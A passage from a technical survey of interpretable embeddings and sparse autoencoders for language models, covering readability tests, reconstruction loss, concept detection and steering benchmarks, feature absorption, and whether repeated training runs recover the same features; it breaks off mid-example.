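Murphy and colleagues compared NNSE with SVD at several sizes. On their five behavioural tests, SVD did best with 200 to 300 dimensions. NNSE did much worse than SVD at small sizes but kept improving as dimensions were added, and needed at least 1,000 to match SVD's best results. SVD needs fewer dimensions because every word uses all of them. In the largest NNSE model, the average word used only 51 of the 1,000 dimensions, so its embedding was longer than a 300-dimensional SVD vector but had fewer nonzero numbers.

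A further test used brain scans of nine people thinking about the properties of 60 familiar things, such as vegetables and tools. Murphy and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict the scans for 58 of the words from their embeddings, then used it to predict the scans for the other two. They counted a success if the two predictions matched the real scans better when paired correctly than when swapped. The best NNSE and SVD models did almost equally well. But Murphy and colleagues point out that noise in the scans may limit how well any embedding can do, so the test could miss a real difference.

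The word intrusion results were much further apart. The table shows the percentage of dimensions for which the majority of workers found the intruder.

| dimensions | NNSE | SVD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86% | 28% |
| 300 | 92% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 44% |

NNSE was therefore most readable at 300 dimensions but performed best at 1,000. The fall from 92% to 72% is too large to be sampling error, since each figure comes from about 300 items and the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. The score may fall because dimensions in a larger model stand for finer distinctions, as Chang and colleagues suspected of models with many topics. Of five randomly chosen dimensions in the 1,000-dimensional model, one lists "delhi, india, bombay, chennai, madras", in which any intruder would be obvious. Another lists "nosy, averse, leery, unsympathetic, snotty", which share a vaguer theme.

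The choice between 300 and 1,000 dimensions may not matter much in practice. In a first comparison at 300 dimensions, Murphy and colleagues judged NNSE and SVD about equally successful on the behavioural tests. At 1,000 dimensions, NNSE was still far more readable than SVD at any size.

One figure in their results is wrong. They report that 99.95% of the entries in the 1,000-dimensional model are zero, which would mean an average of only 0.5 nonzero weights per word. In the same table they report 51.1 per word, which implies that 94.9% of the entries are zero.

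### Recoded embeddings on practical tasks

Subramanian and colleagues tested *SPINE* and the sparse coding method of Faruqui and colleagues, using each to turn 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors into 1,000-dimensional ones. The table reports word similarity as the rank correlation with human ratings times 100, and the other tasks as percent accuracy. In the noun phrase task, a classifier decides which two words of a three-word phrase belong together.

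| | GloVe | Faruqui, from GloVe | SPINE, from GloVe | word2vec | Faruqui, from word2vec | SPINE, from word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word intrusion | 23.0 | 28.2 | 68.4 | 26.1 | 41.8 | 74.8 |
| sentiment | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| question type | 82.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| sports news | 95.5 | 95.6 | 96.2 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| religion news | 79.4 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
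| computer news | 71.7 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| noun phrases | 73.1 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
| word similarity | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 62.8 |

Each intrusion item had five words, so guessing would score 20%, and the original GloVe dimensions scored barely above that. *SPINE*'s dimensions were by far the most readable. The comparison somewhat favours *SPINE*, because Subramanian and colleagues tuned it for coherent dimensions, while Faruqui and colleagues tuned their method for word similarity.

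On the practical tasks, *SPINE* beat the original GloVe vectors in six of seven cases but the original word2vec vectors in only three. Many of the differences are small. The sports test has 796 articles, so one percentage point is about eight articles.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest that sparse dimensions help because they represent a word's main characteristics directly, which makes classification easier. But Faruqui and colleagues' method also beat the original vectors on five of seven tasks, even though its dimensions were much less readable. Some of the gain may come from having more dimensions, since a classifier with 1,000 inputs can draw finer distinctions than one with 300. A dense embedding with 1,000 dimensions would have been a useful control.

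Word similarity is the only task on which recoding never helped. Rotating the axes leaves similarities unchanged, but sparse coding discards part of each vector and changes the distances between words.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE also discards part of each activation. To measure the effect, researchers replace the activations in a language model with the rebuilt versions and check how much worse the model predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, express the result as

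(H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with reconstructed activations, and H₀ is the loss with the activations set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

A model can perform considerably worse with rebuilt activations even when the score is high. Suppose the loss is 2 normally, 10 with the activations set to zero, and 2.4 with rebuilt activations. The score is then (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2) = 0.95. But if the loss uses natural logarithms, the increase of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability about a third lower than it does with the original activations.

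The missing part can matter most in unfamiliar situations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They compared the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). On requests similar to the training data, a classifier trained on rebuilt activations had an AUC only 0.002 lower than one trained on the originals. On new kinds of request, including unfamiliar tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, the gap grew to 0.048. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the gap only to 0.039.

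Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better results on other measures. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on the same activations and compared them on eight measures. Several kinds designed for more accurate reconstruction scored similarly on the other measures. The Matryoshka SAE, which consists of nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activations on their own, had slightly less accurate reconstruction but did best on five of the eight.

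Average readability can also be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE with a huge dictionary for activations of N numbers. It uses N latents to reconstruct the activations, and the rest respond to particular word pairs. Almost all of its latents would be easy to explain, but the N used for reconstruction might be unreadable. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

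They also changed the training penalty to discourage latents active on more than about a tenth of all tokens, because such latents are often hard to explain. The change removed most of them and made reconstruction slightly worse, while frequency-weighted readability stayed the same or improved.

### Detecting a known concept

If latents stand for real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them might be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses the whole activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 binary classification datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on them. For comparison, they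 trained five ordinary kinds of classifier directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

Their main comparison imitates someone who must choose a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the classifier that did best in validation, once from the ordinary methods alone and once with the SAE classifiers included. Including the SAE classifiers made the average test result slightly worse when training data was plentiful and balanced, and did not improve it when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. Compared directly with logistic regression, the SAE classifiers had no overall advantage when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

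A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" illustrates the last problem. It recognised English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent was not active on the French phrase. The label was easy to understand but omitted the fact that the latent was tied to English.

The conclusion depended heavily on the strength of the alternatives. When SAE classifiers and ordinary classifiers both used only the last token of each text, the SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets. Using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to use the whole text by learning which tokens to attend to.

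There was also a trade-off within the SAEs. Classifiers did better with more latents, and less sparse SAEs did better than sparser ones, but a short list of latents is easier for a person to inspect.

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to help detect harmful intent, because a classifier based on a few clear concepts should still work when the wording changes. An ordinary linear classifier was almost perfect even on kinds of request not seen in training, with an AUC above 0.999. Single latents could not fit the training data. Combinations of about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse on the new requests. These results, together with negative results from other groups, led the team to lower the priority of basic SAE research, though they kept SAEs as one tool among others.

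In a discussion of these results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that this kind of experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether an SAE divides activations into the right concepts. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, a classifier limited to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He thinks a fairer test would let a person use the labels to decide which latents a classifier may use.

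The objection is sound for the comparison with ordinary classifiers, and Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure a perfect SAE would beat those classifiers. It doesn't explain the gap between the classifiers on original and rebuilt activations. Both could use every direction, so that gap is a limitation of the SAE itself.

### Steering towards a known concept

The best latents for detecting a concept are not necessarily the best for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the public labels of SAE latents, and a language model wrote 144 training examples for each. One of the simplest methods, difference in means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

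The table gives average scores. The detection score is AUC. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is the harmonic mean of the ratings for fluency, instruction and concept, so a zero on any of the three makes the score zero.

| method | detection | steering |
|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | | 0.615 |
| difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| word counts | 0.914 | |
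| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Much of the SAEs' failure at detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the label and picked the latent that best separated the training examples, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, which is still only about as good as a classifier that counts words. Steering did not improve, so the latent that best detects a concept is not necessarily the one that best produces it.

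Jørgensen and Hansen later showed that better-chosen latents can steer almost as well as LoRA. Steering still trailed prompting overall, but it nearly matched prompting on their separate rating of whether the text included the concept, so most of the remaining gap must lie in fluency and following the instruction. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. Wu and colleagues likewise found that, for every steering method they tested, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well. This loss comes from changing the activations and would remain even if every latent had a perfect label.

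*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* found only a weak correlation between an SAE's readability and its usefulness for steering, so choosing an SAE for its readability helps only a little. The study then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, which improved steering by about 52% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, the correlation between readability and steering fell to around zero and was sometimes negative, so readability is a poor guide to steering once researchers can find effective latents more directly.

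### Dictionary size, splitting and absorption

The number of dimensions affects both readability and performance, but not always in the same direction. NNSE did better on tasks with 1,000 dimensions than with 300, but its dimensions were less readable. Subramanian and colleagues found the opposite pattern with SPINE. With 2,000 or more dimensions, its dimensions were more readable, but it did much worse on practical tasks. With 500, its dimensions were less readable.

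They explain the danger of large dictionaries with an extreme case, in which every word has its own dimension. Each dimension would be perfectly clear, but "loan" would be no more similar to "wage" than to "river". The embedding would have lost the relations between words that made compression worthwhile.

In SAEs, larger dictionaries can lead to feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace one broad latent. For example, a latent for words that start with S might split into one for capital S and one for lowercase s. Both are readable, but someone who wants to detect the initial letter now needs to find and combine them.

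Feature absorption is harder to notice. Karvonen and colleagues explain it with a latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Suppose that the two features have directions s and t, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other, and that the activation for "short" is s + t. There are two ways to encode it:

- Keep the features separate. Both latents are active with a weight of 1, so the total weight is 2.
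- Change the direction of the "short" latent to (s + t)/√2. This latent alone rebuilds the activation with a weight of √2, or 1.41.

Both codes give a perfect reconstruction, but the second is sparser, so training favours it. The "starts with S" latent then fails to activate on "short". The same thing can happen whenever one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" and "red" implies "colour". Similarly, in the "harbour" example for NNSE, the weight on water fell to zero when a more closely matching direction became available.

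Absorption makes a latent's label misleading, but the latent looks just as readable. If the latent is active on 95% of words that start with S and on nothing else, every activating example a reader sees will fit the label "starts with S". Someone who uses the latent as a detector will miss the other 5%, which can be an arbitrary set of words.

To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to recognise a token's first letter. They find the main latents for that letter, including any that result from splitting, and look for tokens that the classifier gets right but these latents miss. They count a case as absorption if another active latent points partly in the classifier's direction and accounts for at least 40% of the activation's component along that direction.

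In most kinds of SAE, absorption became worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Results also became worse on a test of removing an unwanted clue from a classifier. Researchers train the classifier on male professors and female nurses, so that it confuses profession with gender, then switch off a fixed number of gender-related latents and check whether it recognises professions better. Splitting may partly explain the worse test results, because a fixed number of latents covers less of a concept when it is spread over many.

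Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoided this decline. Their smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations without the more specific latents, so training tends to keep general features intact. How much a larger dictionary hurts performance therefore depends on how researchers train it. It also depends on the task, since dictionary size made little difference to the classifiers of Kantamneni and colleagues.

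### Finding unknown concepts

In the detection and steering tests, researchers started with a concept and looked for a latent to match. *Position* (2025) argues that this is the wrong use for SAEs, and that they are most valuable for discovering concepts that researchers didn't specify in advance. For instance, a researcher might use them to find out what is biasing a model's output or which details in medical records predict a patient's health.

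The studies with negative results give some support to this view. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. In their data, only the harmless requests included questions, so a classifier could have succeeded without recognising harm. They corrected the data before their main comparison, so the ordinary classifiers benefited from the SAE too.

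Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. A latent for ungrammatical text led them to sentences that look wrong but that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and their majority verdict disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Another latent revealed that the AI-written texts in a different dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. But the researchers could also make both discoveries by looking at the examples on which plain logistic regression responded most strongly, so discovery, too, needs to be compared with simpler methods.

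*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, from December 2025, embeds each document by passing it through a language model and recording the highest value that each of about 65,000 latents reaches anywhere in the text. Nearly every dimension of the embedding has a label. To compare two collections of documents, researchers look for the latents whose frequencies differ most between them.

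With this method, they found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than nine other leading models, by 20 percentage points. Asking a language model to list the differences directly used two to eight times as many tokens and, on average, found smaller differences. The researchers used a ready-made SAE, and the comparison leaves out its training. They still used language models to improve labels, summarise the findings and check them.

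A second experiment tested whether the method could find unexpected connections. The researchers hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian with many emojis, some explained baseball rules in slang, and some presented conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The researchers then calculated NPMI, the measure behind many topic coherence scores, for pairs of latents. They recovered the hidden patterns by keeping pairs that often occurred together although their labels had little in common. A language model that read the same texts found the patterns only some of the time, depending on the order in which it read them.

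On real collections, the researchers also compared a correlated topic model. They relabelled the texts with a language model to check whether the concepts in each pair occurred together. The SAE's pairs held up better than those from the topic model or from a language model working alone. A person still had to pick out the interesting pairs.

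## Do repeated runs find the same features?

Repeated runs usually find some of the same features, but the share ranges from most of them to almost none, depending on the method and its settings. LSA returns the same dimensions every time, but ICA, topic models and sparse coding usually start from random numbers, as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do, and can return different ones.

### Icasso: run ICA many times

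ICA returns as many components as the user asks for, without indicating which ones are reliable. *Icasso* (Himberg and Hyvärinen, 2003) distinguishes two reasons a component may be unreliable. The algorithm may stop at a local optimum even though other solutions are as good or better. And even an algorithm that always found the best solution might find different components in a different sample of data.

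Their software tests the algorithm by restarting FastICA from new random values. It tests the effect of the sample by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new data set from the original one with replacement. Users can also do both at once. Icasso then pools the components from all the runs:

1. It computes the correlation between every two components and ignores the sign.
2. It merges the most similar components into clusters, step by step, until it reaches the number of clusters the user wants.
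3. It scores each cluster by the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to all other components.

A cluster whose members have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.10 to components outside it scores 0.85 out of a possible 1. In a tight cluster, nearly every run has produced almost the same component, and the cluster's most central member is a more reliable estimate than the result of any single run.

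Himberg and Hyvärinen tried this on two minutes of magnetic recordings from 122 sensors around a person's head, which they compressed to 20 dimensions. Fifteen runs gave 300 components, which they sorted into 20 clusters. The tightest clusters included two for eye movements, one for the heartbeat and one for a digital watch. The fourth tightest reappeared whenever they repeated the experiment, but they couldn't explain it. Two components for the muscles used in biting became less reliable in some repetitions, although their source was known. How reliably a component reappears therefore doesn't always match how well its source is understood.

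### Pairing the features of two runs

To compare just two runs, researchers usually pair each feature in one with a feature in the other. The order of the features is arbitrary, so they have to pair them by similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Suppose that two runs each found three directions, with these cosines between them:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
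|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Matching the most similar pair first, then the next, pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. That leaves A3 with B3, for a total of 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.25 = 2.05. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A2 with B3, its second-best match, which leaves B2 for A3. The total is then 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.75 = 2.50, the highest of the six possible pairings.

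A simpler rule matches each feature to its nearest direction and lets several features share a partner. Under this rule, A2 and A3 would both match B2. The choice of rule rarely matters in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tried both on SAEs and got nearly identical sets of matched latents. But the Hungarian algorithm is much slower. EleutherAI needed eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory to pair two dictionaries of 131,000 latents.

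### Topics that return and topics that don't

*How Many Topics?* (Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham, 2014) used this kind of pairing to choose the number of topics, which users of a topic model normally have to set in advance. With a suitable number, the same topics should return on each run. With too many, the model has to split subjects arbitrarily, and with too few it has to merge them arbitrarily, so the topics should vary from run to run.

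Greene and colleagues compared topics by their ranked top words. The lists "album, music, best, award, win" and "sport, best, win, medal, award" share three of their seven distinct words, an overlap of 0.43. But the strongest words differ, so they computed the overlap for the first word alone, then for the first two words, and so on, and averaged the results. The five overlaps are 0, 0, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.43, which average 0.15. To measure the agreement between two models, they paired the models' topics with the Hungarian algorithm and averaged the similarity of the pairs.

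*How Many Topics? Stability Analysis for Topic Models* (Greene et al., 2014) tests whether repeated runs of non-negative matrix factorisation find the same topics. This method approximates a table of word counts by the product of two smaller tables without negative entries. For each number of topics from 2 to 12, the paper compares a reference model fitted to the whole collection with 100 models fitted to random samples of 80% of the documents. For BBC news articles on five subjects, agreement with the reference model peaked at five topics. For *New York Times* articles from four sections, agreement dipped at four topics, apparently because many runs split sport into baseball and basketball while others did not.

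Choosing the most stable model can also lead to topics that are too broad. Agreement was high when the model divided articles from the *Irish Times* into two topics, one about sport and the other about everything else.

In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) examined 35 recent papers proposing neural topic models and found that none had compared stability. They then compared four neural models with MALLET, a widely used program that fits LDA by Gibbs sampling. They ran each model ten times, matched topics between every two runs, and measured the distance between the word rankings of each matched pair. The distance is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for rankings with no words in common.

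In their main comparison, each run used different, randomly chosen settings, because users have no reliable way to find the best ones. In an appendix, they report runs that differ only in the seed. The table shows average distances for models with 50 topics and a vocabulary of 15,000 words, fitted to Wikipedia articles and to summaries of bills in the US Congress.

| | Wikipedia, settings vary | Wikipedia, only seed varies | bills, settings vary | bills, only seed varies |
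|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALLET | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| SCHOLAR | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| SCHOLAR with help from BERT | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| D-VAE | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| contextualized topic model | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

MALLET has the smallest distance in every column, but much of its lead comes from varying the settings. With fixed settings, D-VAE is almost as stable on Wikipedia, though the documents assigned to each topic still vary much more between its runs than between MALLET's (0.90 against 0.62). With 200 topics and fixed settings, the BERT-assisted version of SCHOLAR was more stable than MALLET on the bills.

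D-VAE also had the highest NPMI score in the comparison of coherence scores. When its settings varied, it found a topic about storms in each run, but the topic's top words changed greatly. One run had "storm", "hurricane" and "winds", while the least similar run had "dvorak", "southwestward" and "dissipation". A reader might give both lists the same label, but a researcher who used the top words to describe a collection would describe it differently after each run.

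### Word embeddings whose neighbours change

With dense word embeddings, even which words are near each other can change between runs. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) measured stability as the overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in two embeddings. The researchers trained word2vec three times on about 28,000 sentences from the arts pages of the *New York Times*, each time from a new random start. On average, two runs shared only four of the ten nearest neighbours of "international". All three lists included "metropolitan" and "national", but only the first had "debut" and "folk", and only the second had "bard" and "chicago".

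Rotating an embedding leaves each word's neighbours unchanged, so different axes cannot explain this result. Any method that looks for readable dimensions in word2vec vectors therefore starts from data that may depend on the random seed. GloVe was the most stable of the three methods in the study. PPMI compressed by SVD came close, and it has no random component. *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2018) found that instability was worse in small collections, and it advises against relying on distances from a single embedding.

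The papers that introduced NNSE, the sparse coding of Faruqui and colleagues, and *SPINE* do not report whether repeated runs find the same dimensions. All three methods solve problems that can have many solutions, so some of the dimensions they find in one run might not appear in another. Their word intrusion scores measure only how readable the dimensions of one run were.

### Two autoencoders for the same activations

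In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained two TopK autoencoders on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, differing only in their random seeds.

Each latent has a vector in both the encoder and the decoder, so Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave the latent the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Suppose the cosines in the table above are for decoder vectors, and the encoder vectors give the same three pairs, with cosines of 0.90 for A1, 0.60 for A2 and 0.72 for A3. A2 then fails because its encoder cosine is below 0.7, so the two runs share two of the three features.

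By this rule, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, where both researchers work, reported 53% for autoencoders of the same size on the same layer, so the exact figure is uncertain. Either way, about half of each autoencoder's features had no close counterpart in the other.

A cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees, is much closer than chance would typically produce. In the 768 dimensions of this layer, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked the threshold on a smaller model by rotating one of two dictionaries at random, and no pair reached 0.7. They also found that the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while those of a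 latent and its second-best match were almost uncorrelated. Pairs that pass the threshold therefore seem to respond to the same thing.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent independently had a 42% chance of appearing in each of the other runs, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. The share found in only one run fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

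Gerasimov and colleagues measured this likelihood for individual latents by training 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That is much higher than 42%, but the language model, layer and dictionary size differed, and their rule compares only decoder vectors. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer.

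### Width, sparsity and activation function

The share of features that two runs have in common depends heavily on how researchers build the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlapped less. For Llama 3 8B, the largest language model they tested, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their features. Both the model and the width changed in this comparison, so the lower figure can't be attributed to width alone.

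Allowing more active latents per token also reduced the overlap. Training for longer increased it, but some latents still almost never reappeared. Their share levelled off at about 8% when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens.

The table shows some of their results for GPT-2, all with dictionaries of the same size. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

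| autoencoder | active latents per token | explained variance | stable | unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At about 60 active latents, the L1 autoencoder is far more stable than TopK but reconstructs the activations less accurately. Its lower accuracy doesn't fully explain its greater stability. L1 with 91 active latents explains almost the same share of the variance as TopK with 32, but 76% of the L1 latents are stable, compared with 62% of the TopK latents. JumpReLU with 93 active latents is as accurate as TopK with 80 and has more stable latents.

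Lim and colleagues found an extreme case in Pythia 70M when they compared three runs with different seeds. 64% of latents had a match in both other runs when 64 were active at a time. The share was 56% with 128 active and 3% with 256 active. Most latents in the 256-active dictionary were hardly ever active, but even among the rest, only about 16% had a match in both other runs.

These results help explain why earlier studies found more overlap between runs. Paulo and Belrose cite two, by Leask and colleagues and by Braun and colleagues, in which over 90% of latents reappeared when GPT-2 autoencoders were retrained. Those autoencoders had smaller dictionaries and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. When Paulo and Belrose trained their own L1 autoencoders on GPT-2, they also found more overlap than with TopK. The earlier figures may well be right for the smaller L1 autoencoders, but they do not apply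 to the larger TopK dictionaries that researchers adopted later.

The similarity measure is a less likely explanation. Braun and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the other run, without requiring one-to-one pairs. Paulo and Belrose compared that measure with their own and found little difference.

### When two runs share a starting point

Agreement between two autoencoders is weak evidence of stability if both started from the same random values. Balagansky and colleagues got good results when they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents from neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that it had used the same seed for every autoencoder in the collection, and concluded that the good results probably depended on this.

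Suppose two latents start in the same direction, and each still has a cosine of 0.85 with it after training. If they have otherwise changed in unrelated ways, their cosine with each other is about 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. They would pass the threshold of 0.7 even though training gave them nothing in common. This is a realistic concern, because Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders can score well on several tests while their decoder directions stay close to their random starting values. Some of the matches may be genuine, since neighbouring layers have similar activations, but only runs with different seeds can show how many.

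*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) may have the same problem. It compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose. For one kind of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of common features rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. In two of the three example pairs in the paper, the latent has the same position number in both dictionaries. With thousands of positions, this would be very unlikely if the starting values were unrelated. The runs therefore probably used the same seed, and the overlap might have been lower with different seeds.

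Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained autoencoders from different seeds on the same data in the same order. This isolates the effect of the starting values, which Icasso tests by restarting the algorithm. It does not show which latents would reappear with a new sample of text, which Icasso tests by bootstrapping and Greene and colleagues tested with random subsets of documents. Lim and colleagues expect a fixed data order to make runs easier to match, so overlap between completely separate training runs may be even lower.

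### Readable latents that don't return

A latent that is easy to explain may not appear in the next run. In one of Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 on a detection test where guessing would score 0.5. The latent paired with this one in the other autoencoder responded to single characters or short fragments inside longer words. Latents that appeared in more runs had higher scores on average, but many found in only one run also had good explanations.

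Gerasimov and colleagues found that explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents but only 11% of stable ones, while explanations of stable latents more often mentioned phrases. GPT-5 could tell from an explanation alone whether a latent was stable, with 88% accuracy. The unstable latents also contributed less to the reconstruction. Removing a set of stable latents did more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often.

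Good scores for a whole autoencoder don't guarantee repeatable features either. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens often came close to the reference in reconstruction and in tests with a single latent, but one kind shared only 2% of its features with the reference. That autoencoder might be good enough for reconstruction, but a researcher who wants to study a particular latent should first check whether it reappears in other runs.

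Repeated runs can also expose a problem that explanation scores don't reveal. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, much as Heap et al. had done with Pythia, and some of the latents again received high detection scores. But at most of the matching thresholds, few of them reappeared across seeds, while a large share of the latents from the trained GPT-2 did.

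## Why do runs disagree, and can it be fixed?

Runs disagree partly because training fails to find the best dictionary and partly because there may be no single best one. Researchers can make runs agree more, but even close agreement doesn't prove that the features are real, and the methods have usually reduced accuracy, discarded most of the latents, or required many extra runs.

### Four sources of disagreement

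Two runs of the same method can differ for four reasons:

- They may find the same directions in a different order. This is harmless, and matching latents by similarity removes it.
- Training may stop at a local optimum although a better solution exists.
- Several dictionaries may fit the data equally well, so even perfect training has to settle on one of them arbitrarily.
- The data may break the method's assumptions. A sparse autoencoder treats every activation as a sum of a few fixed directions. If a language model represents some concept by a plane or a curve, the autoencoder has to cover it with several directions, and their positions may depend on the seed.

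Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, an autoencoder trained on a random part of it ends up with the same features as one trained on all of it, if four conditions hold. Both runs must minimise the same loss, the samples must give a reliable estimate of that loss, training must approach the optimum, and all optimal solutions must contain the same features. More data alone does not guarantee the last two.

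### When is there only one answer?

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, studied the last of these conditions for sparse dictionary learning. They assume that each item is a weighted sum of at most k directions from an unknown dictionary. The data then determine the dictionary under two conditions:

- No two different codes with at most k active directions produce the same vector. This is true if any 2k directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
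- The data contain enough different mixtures of every possible combination of k directions.

Any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds all the data exactly, with at most k active directions per item, must then have the same directions, apart from their order, length and sign. When k = 1, for example, every item lies on a line through the origin along one of the dictionary's directions, so any other dictionary that rebuilds the data needs a direction along each of those lines.

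Overcomplete dictionaries can meet the first condition, and random directions almost always do if the data have enough dimensions. The second is far harder to guarantee. For randomly mixed data, Hillar and Sommer's theorem assumes k + 1 items for each combination of k active directions. With 16,384 directions and two active at a time, that is about 400 million items. With 64 active, as in the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, it is more than 10¹⁸⁰. These amounts are sufficient but not necessary, and experiments suggest that much less data can be enough. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the unique answer.

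Later results change the assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder has a unique and correct solution when features are so sparse that almost every item contains only one.

### Two dictionaries for the same data

A small example shows how uniqueness can fail. Take four vectors in two dimensions:

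- a = (1, 0)
- b = (0.5, 0.87)
- c = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d = (−1, 0)

Suppose one run learns the dictionary a, b, d and another learns a, c, d. Both are overcomplete, with three directions for two dimensions.

| vector | code in the first run | code in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | a |
| b | b | a + c |
| c | b + d | c |
| d | d | d |

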